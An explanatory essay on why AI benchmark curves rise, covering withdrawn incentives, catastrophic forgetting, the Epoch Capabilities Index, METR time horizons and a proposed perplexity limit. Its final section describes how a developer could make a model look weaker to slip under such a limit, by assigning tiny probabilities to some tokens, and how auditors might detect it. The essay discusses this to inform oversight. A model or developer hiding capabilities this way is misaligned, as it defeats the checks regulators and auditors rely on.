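Performance sometimes holds steady after a payment is withdrawn because another payment still depends on it. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) studied eight British measures that lost their payments in 2006 or 2011 and found that performance on most of them stayed stable. Medical practices went on checking the blood pressure of 92 to 94 percent of patients with heart disease, diabetes or a past stroke. But they could still earn money for keeping these patients' blood pressure below a limit, which they could not show without measuring it.

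In 2016 Scotland abolished the whole scheme, including these indirect payments, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 measures in the two countries. Three years later, Scotland had fallen significantly behind England on ten of them, including foot checks for people with diabetes, where it fell behind by 22.8 points. But the countries did not differ significantly in flu vaccination or in the use of drugs that prevent blood clots in heart patients. One possible reason for the drug result is that renewing a prescription takes little effort, whereas a foot check needs staff time every year.

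Benzer and Young, in *Sustainability of Quality Improvement Following Removal of Pay-for-Performance Incentives*, found that improvements persisted more fully in American veterans' hospitals. Care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia improved under a reward and stayed better for up to three years after it ended. The hospitals may have permanently adopted new standards of care, according to *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care*, a study that reviews this evidence. Benzer and Young had no comparison group, so the improvement may reflect standards that were rising everywhere.

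A temporary reward might leave performance worse than no reward at all. Ho and colleagues compared the effects of starting and ending payments to British doctors for 14 kinds of care. After three years, starting the payments had raised recorded quality by a median of 1.4 points, while ending them had lowered it by 3.9. Payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation. But the method may understate what the payments achieved. Care was already improving before the payments began in 2004, and Ho and colleagues counted only gains beyond that trend, which some measures could not have sustained because they were already near 100 percent.

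### Why a new model may lack an old skill

A saved model keeps its skills because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. Users can still lose access to those skills if the developer stops offering the model.

A developer chooses training data, practice environments and internal tests again for its next model, whether it trains that model from scratch or continues from older weights. If staff no longer test a skill, they may not notice that a change has damaged it.

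Training a model on one task can also worsen its performance on another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a toy model has one weight, $w$, and its error is $(w-1)^2$ on chess and $(w-3)^2$ on coding. Training on chess alone sets $w$ to 1 and reduces the chess error to 0. If the developer then trains only on coding, $w$ moves to 3 and the chess error rises to 4. Training on an equal mix of both tasks sets $w$ to 2, with an error of 1 on each.

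Real models have billions of weights and can often do both tasks well, but developers may have to keep including examples of the old task in training to preserve the skill. Post-training causes a milder loss, making models worse at predicting ordinary text, the task they learned first.

### Chess and writing

Language models' chess ability depends heavily on what developers put in the training data. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight found that an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, played well, while newer models were much worse at first. Willison (2024) notes that no other company's models had shown any talent for chess, and thinks the likely reason is that OpenAI had included chess games in its training data.

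Dynomight then got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the older model, mainly by showing it three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. So GPT-4o still had much of the skill, but ordinary prompts did not bring it out. A model can also score low on an old test because the prompt does not bring out a skill it still has.

Progress in reasoning did not make later models strong at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models and rated OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its low effort setting, at 758, a beginner's level. The blogger jonathan (2026) wrote in July that language models were still barely at novice level. Training on chess itself does help, and *ChessArena* (2025) greatly improved a small model that way.

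These results show that a skill can stay weak when developers have little reason to train it. They do not show what happens when a reward ends, because chess was never a major benchmark for language models. Epoch AI describes the broader significance of chess as low in *Chess Puzzles*, its set of 100 new puzzles.

Writing is a closer example of a skill that developers worked on and then neglected. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 in February 2025 partly for its writing, but users complained that GPT-5.2, released that December, was harder to read. "I think we just screwed that up," the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers in January 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that Altman said "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another", and that OpenAI had put most of its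 effort into skills such as reasoning and coding.

Multitask theory predicts this outcome when two skills compete for the same staff. But the evidence is users' complaints and an executive's explanation, not a test of both models. GPT-4.5 was also an unusually large model, which may have helped its writing.

### Benchmarks that developers stopped advertising

A better test is to run new models on benchmarks that companies now rarely advertise. GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, was not among the 15 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found most often in announcements from 2025. The skill had still persisted, because the models that Cheng and colleagues tested solved nearly all of its problems, old or new.

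Harder mathematics tests still rewarded arithmetic, however, since a model that makes arithmetic mistakes will struggle with competition problems. British doctors likewise kept measuring blood pressure because they still earned money for controlling it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, but this does not fully test withdrawal either, because companies went on competing on other coding benchmarks.

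Narrower skills would be more informative, but companies often report a benchmark result for only one model, so outsiders would have to test the later models themselves. They would also have to account for how companies choose what to report. If a company drops a benchmark because its new model did badly on it, the low score caused the withdrawal rather than resulting from it.

### Customers as a lasting reward

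AI companies would still have a strong reason to improve their models' coding if every coding benchmark closed. Fortune (2025) describes coding as one of the most competitive business uses of AI, and reports that by some figures Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers. Shopify, Zoom and other companies tried GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its release. Such customers can partly replace an audit test, because they see whether a model works on their own tasks.

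Customers can also get a company to return to a neglected skill. After the complaints about GPT-5.2, Altman said OpenAI hoped to make future versions much better at writing than GPT-4.5. This resembles the restoration of Kaiser's reward for cervical screening, although Altman's statement doesn't show that the writing has improved.

But customers reward only what they notice and are willing to pay for. In December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told Fortune that this also helped the company "define things that can be deprioritized". Skills that few customers pay for, such as playing chess or speaking a rare language, are more likely to be deprioritized. A benchmark may be the main incentive to improve them, so closing it would probably matter more.

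### An experiment for AI developers

None of this evidence isolates what AI developers do when a benchmark incentive ends. In *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn*, Bruce Guthrie, who worked on the British study of the 12 measures, suggests that health services should choose at random which doctors lose a payment. A leaderboard could similarly choose at random which skills to stop scoring.

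Suppose that a leaderboard ranks models on 40 skills. Its operators randomly choose 20 of these and announce that they will no longer count. For the next two years they keep testing every new model on all 40, using new questions, but publish no results for the dropped skills. If $D$ is the average score on the dropped skills and $K$ is the average on the skills they kept, the effect of withdrawal is

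$$(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}) - (K_{\text{after}} - K_{\text{before}}).$$

If the dropped skills improve from 70 to 76 while the others improve from 70 to 84, the effect is 6 − 14, or −8 points. The dropped skills still improve because models are getting better in general, so looking only for falling scores would miss the effect.

The operators would also need to test each skill in an unfamiliar format. If the 8-point gap appeared only in the usual format, developers had mostly stopped preparing for the test. If it appeared in both, the new models had less of the skill than they would otherwise have had. The skills would have to be fairly unrelated, because training on those that still counted could also improve the dropped ones and make the effect look too small. The operators could then compare dropped skills that customers pay for with those they don't, to find out how far sales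 can replace a benchmark as a reward.

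## What does a rising benchmark curve represent?

A rising benchmark curve shows that newer AI systems score higher, but not why. The cause may be broader skill, preparation for the test, more computing per question, better tools around the model, or a change in which tests analysts plot. In 2024, progress sped up on three of four measures. Those three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers train for directly. Combining many tests into one index gives a longer curve, but the index still includes any gains from preparing for all the tests at once.

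### How equal slopes can have different causes

Skill and preparation are properties of the model, but the other three causes come from how evaluators use or measure it. A model may write ten pages of reasoning for each question where an older one wrote a paragraph. The software around the model may improve, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If a curve combines several tests, analysts can change its slope by adding or dropping tests.

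Suppose scores on two benchmarks each start at 20 percent and rise 12 points a year. The tests stay the same, so only four causes apply.

| Points gained per year | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Broader skill | 9 | 3 |
| Test-specific preparation | 1 | 6 |
| More computing per question | 1 | 2 |
| Better tools | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

After three years both scores are at 56 percent, and a forecaster who extends the lines predicts 80 percent for year 5. Then a newer test becomes popular, and developers prepare their models for that one instead. Because developers choose the training data again for each model, their next models may get the same preparation for the old test as before, or none.

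| Score in year 5 (%) | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast | 80 | 80 |
| If preparation stops improving | 78 | 68 |
| If new models get no preparation | 75 | 50 |

In the last row, B's score is lower than it was in year 3, even though skill kept rising by 3 points a year. The forecast for A is nearly right in both cases. The forecaster could not have worked out which benchmark was which from the first three years of scores.

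Forecasts can also be too low. If developers start preparing for a test they had ignored, its curve may suddenly become twice as steep, and an observer could mistake this for a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change in the pace of progress on four measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. The second is the research organisation METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The third combines several mathematics tests, and the fourth is based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

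Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of scores, added a little more data and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits all the past results, because a flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly.

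On the first three measures, two separate straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the change to April 2024 for the index, whose growth rate nearly doubled, and to October 2024 for the time horizon, whose growth rate rose by 40 percent.

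WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that targeted training may explain the difference. Developers have focused their reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, rather than on conditions like WeirdML's, which give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It also warns that it could easily have missed a change of pace, because it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

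Targeted training is a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Epoch points out that reasoning models arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and more computing per question. A test that allows five attempts and no tools also limits how much a model can gain from better tools or long sessions of trial and error, so those could explain part of the difference.

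"Three out of four" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the three measures overlap. Epoch AI currently lists METR's time horizon and three of the tests in the mathematics measure as inputs to the index. Even if targeting caused the acceleration, the gains could still be real skill, and the proofs that AI found in 2026 show that much of the progress in mathematics was real.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

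Because any single benchmark is too hard for older models or too easy for newer ones, the index joins many tests into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind helped to write and paid for, set out the formula:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

- $\text{score}(m, b)$ is the share of benchmark $b$ that model $m$ gets right.
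- $C_m$ is the model's capability.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals it scores 50 percent.
- $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. It is small if the benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks.
- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

Only the scores are known at the start. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because only the differences between $C$ and $D$ matter, Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

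Suppose two tests each have a slope of 2, with difficulties of 1 and 3. Model X takes only the easier test and scores 88 percent, which implies a capability of 2. Model Y takes only the harder one and scores 50 percent, which implies a capability of 3. Y ranks above X despite its lower score. The two can be compared because other models took both tests, and their results establish how much harder the second test is.

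On this scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between those two. The improvement followed a straight line over time, even though they estimated capabilities without using the models' release dates.

The formula can reveal uneven preparation, because a model whose developer prepares more for one test than for others will score higher there than its capability predicts. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. But if a developer prepares equally for every test, the model's scores all rise together and the formula counts the whole gain as capability.

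The same is true of the amount of computation used per question. When a model has results at several levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses the highest score for each benchmark. The current version covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and it relies on developer-reported scores for 14 of those benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

### One ability, or training for everything?

A single-number index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

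Much of this agreement may simply reflect the passage of time, as Epoch acknowledges. Suppose six models come from three generations, with two models in each. Two tests agree that each generation beats the one before, but they disagree every time about which model is better within a generation. With $d$ as the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ as the number of models, the rank correlation is

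$$1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.83.$$

A customer choosing between this year's models would get no consistent advice from the two tests, despite the high correlation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but customers want all of them and developers can afford to train for them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

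Epoch used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first combination gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation. The second gave positive weight to tests in which models operate computers or do office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on the second combination, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

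This "Claudiness" fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. If improving at agentic tasks automatically improved everything else, these models should also have been exceptional at mathematics, but they weren't. Epoch takes this as a little evidence for the contingent world, though the second component was only borderline statistically significant. Developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries also supports that view. However, rankings agreed more closely after Zhang and colleagues gave 61 small models equal practice, as they would if a general ability underlay the scores.

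The answer matters for anyone who wants to extend the curve to skills that no benchmark covers. Those skills are also improving in a deep world, but in a contingent world they improve only when somebody pays for the training, so a benchmark curve will overstate progress on everything else. Epoch suggests settling the question with an unusual test that developers could not have prepared for. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual.

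### Is the scale even?

Unlike a 10-degree rise on a thermometer, a 10-point rise on a capability index may not mean the same thing at every starting point. The index's formula assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability increases, but there is no strong reason to expect this of chess puzzles, science questions and computer use alike.

The choice of capability scale has little effect on how models rank, but it matters a lot when judging whether progress is speeding up. Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 4, so that progress seems to be accelerating. If we replace each number with its base-2 logarithm, the capabilities become 0, 1 and 2, and progress is steady. Both scales put the models in the same order, and both can fit the same scores if we adjust the shape of the S-curves that relate capability to score. A reported acceleration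 therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

Another objection is that people who write tests after the models exist can pick tasks that current models fail. If the tests of 2025 require more step-by-step reasoning than those of 2023, adding them to an index will favour reasoning models, and the curve will steepen around the time these models appeared. The index would then measure a different mixture of skills at each end of the curve. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may now need AI for harder reasoning.

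One check would be to score each model only on tests released before it, but its developer could have prepared for those tests. Newer tests are harder to prepare for, but their results are more likely to be affected by how the tasks were selected. An acceleration that appeared on both kinds of test would be more convincing than one that appeared on only one kind.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure avoids part of the problem of scale because its unit is time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent has a 50 percent chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert takes. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the expert's.

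METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1. The agent would succeed at 50 percent of two-hour tasks, 73 percent of one-hour tasks and 27 percent of four-hour tasks. To be 80 percent sure of success, a user would have to limit it to tasks of about 46 minutes.

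The table combines METR's own figures for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview with those that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists for the other models.

| Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | About 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours |

METR added the last figure in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had enlarged its set of tasks in January, but METR (2026) acknowledged that few of them were hard enough for the newest models. The time horizon has thus saturated, as other benchmarks have, and cannot show how fast the best models have improved since.

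METR draws the tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the result. The practice environments that AI developers buy generally fit this description too. METR keeps some of the tasks private, which makes leaked answers less likely, but developers can still train on similar tasks. METR also chooses suitable connecting software for each model, so better software can also lengthen the horizon.

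METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, which is some evidence that the trend is not confined to software. The absolute levels differed greatly between fields, however, and this matters for estimating when AI could do a particular job.

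The blog post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that the short tasks tend to be simple, such as a web search, while the long ones require specialist knowledge of programming and machine learning. The time horizon is therefore expressed in a natural unit, hours, but measures a mixture of skills. A model that learns more machine learning will get a longer time horizon even if it is no better at staying on course for hours.

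*METR Time Horizons*, another blog post, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of developers' computing power. A developer that uses 1 percent of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying new chips, but one that already uses half can only double it. The fast part of the curve may therefore reflect a shift toward reinforcement learning that developers can make only once. If so, a forecaster who extends the curve will make the same mistake as the forecaster with benchmark B.

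### How much comes from spending more per question?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how much of the progress on three benchmarks went together with higher spending. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, which gave the cost of running the whole test. They then measured how fast scores rose over time, first ignoring cost and then holding it fixed:

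$$\text{logit}(Y) = \alpha + \beta_t\, t + \beta_p \log(\text{price}) + \epsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the score, $t$ is time in years and $\text{logit}(Y) = \ln\frac{Y}{1-Y}$, a conversion that allows for scores levelling off near 0 and 100 percent. The first calculation leaves out the price term. If adding that term shrinks $\beta_t$, part of the apparent progress over time was associated with paying more.

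The table shows $\beta_t$ for two groups of models. The "best value" group contains models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. The "record" group contains models that had the highest score of their time.

| | Best value, ignoring price | Best value, price held fixed | Record, ignoring price | Record, price held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
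| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| AIME (practice version) | 2.60 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

On GPQA Diamond, about half of the best-value models' progress disappears when the price is fixed. A score of 50 percent would rise to 79 percent in a year if the price could vary, but only to 66 percent at a fixed price. The effect is smaller on the other two benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more there, since it can raise scores without making each answer more expensive.

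The estimate of one half does not carry over to the usual curve of record scores. For the record models on GPQA Diamond, holding the price fixed made no difference. But there were only seven such models, and their prices and scores both rose over time, so the calculation can hardly separate the effect of price from that of time.

A customer who pays for the same amount of reasoning gets the better answers, so higher spending is not score inflation. Spending does affect what a curve implies about future scores, because the cost of matching the record on these tests has been rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, and budgets cannot keep growing at that rate. However, Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of any given score drops 5-fold to 10-fold a year, so last year's record soon becomes affordable.

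### Why progress may look smoother than it is

Forecasters like smooth benchmark curves because they seem safe to extrapolate. Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that part of this smoothness comes from researchers' incentives. A researcher who has found a better method needs to beat the record to publish it, and has less reason to keep tuning the method after beating it.

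Batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network during training, was a major advance, and modern image-recognition networks would do much worse without it. Yet the paper that introduced it reported lowering the best error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent, counting an answer as correct if any of the model's top five guesses was right. Suppose a new method could eventually add 10 points to a benchmark score, but its inventors stop after gaining 1 point and nine later teams each use it to gain another. The curve would show ten small steps, even though all ten points came from one large discovery.

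In the leaderboard game of Chen and colleagues, a developer likewise spends only enough to move just ahead of a rival. But a reader replied with another possible explanation for the ImageNet example. Error rates were already below 5 percent, and some of the test's labels were wrong, so even a great improvement could not have lowered the error rates much. Greenblatt also acknowledges an exception, residual networks, which seem to have beaten the record by a wide margin.

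Others who replied dispute what this implies for the future. One accepts that incentives add points to the curve but doubts that they prevent sudden jumps. Another argues that technologies make their largest jumps when they are new, as aircraft did, and that AI is now mature enough to advance in small steps. On this view, the incentives won't change much either, because many people will still compete for tiny gains on whatever they are trying to build.

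Greenblatt's narrower conclusion holds despite these objections. A smooth curve from a period when researchers competed for small improvements is weak evidence about a period when they have different incentives. For example, a company that kept its best methods secret would have no reason to release the gains one point at a time.

### Perplexity, and a reward for scoring worse

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that has no questions to practise. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should compare how well their models do it. If a text has $N$ tokens and the model gives the $i$-th one a probability of $p_i$, then

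$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Because developers measure perplexity before post-training, practice environments and drilled question formats cannot affect it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own perplexity curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that rapid improvement began only with GPT-5.3. Benchmark scores rose enormously over the same period. If the perplexity measurements are right, nearly all of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and from letting models reason for longer. The curve can't show how much of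 the post-training built skill and how much prepared models for tests. The measurements may also be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and tested on only a small amount of text.

Pachocki wanted to limit AI as well as track it. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not go past each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

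Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives two examples from Kaplan. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability that Anthropic calculates. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

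Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress such a limit would miss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A limit on perplexity might therefore halve the pace of progress at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure would hold for the leading closed models, especially once a limit was in force, because developers would then move their effort into post-training and the old trend would no longer be a guide. The third drawback Kaplan gives is that this shift would itself be dangerous, because reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour.

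Kaplan also objects that developers could very easily game the measure. As with the European Union's label for systemic risk, a developer would gain by making its model look worse, because the limit would then allow it to keep building stronger ones. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to text that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable.

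A developer could do the same thing less conspicuously by training a model with a perplexity of 2 to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. The average loss would rise from 0.69 to 0.82 and perplexity to about 2.28, but the model would predict the other 99 percent of the text as well as before.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think that other companies or auditors would notice blatant tricks, and that the rules could improve over time. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model some extra training to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden. This would be tune-before-test used where developers want low scores instead of high ones. Brief training on ordinary text should teach the model to predict the missing tokens again, and its perplexity would fall back towards 2.
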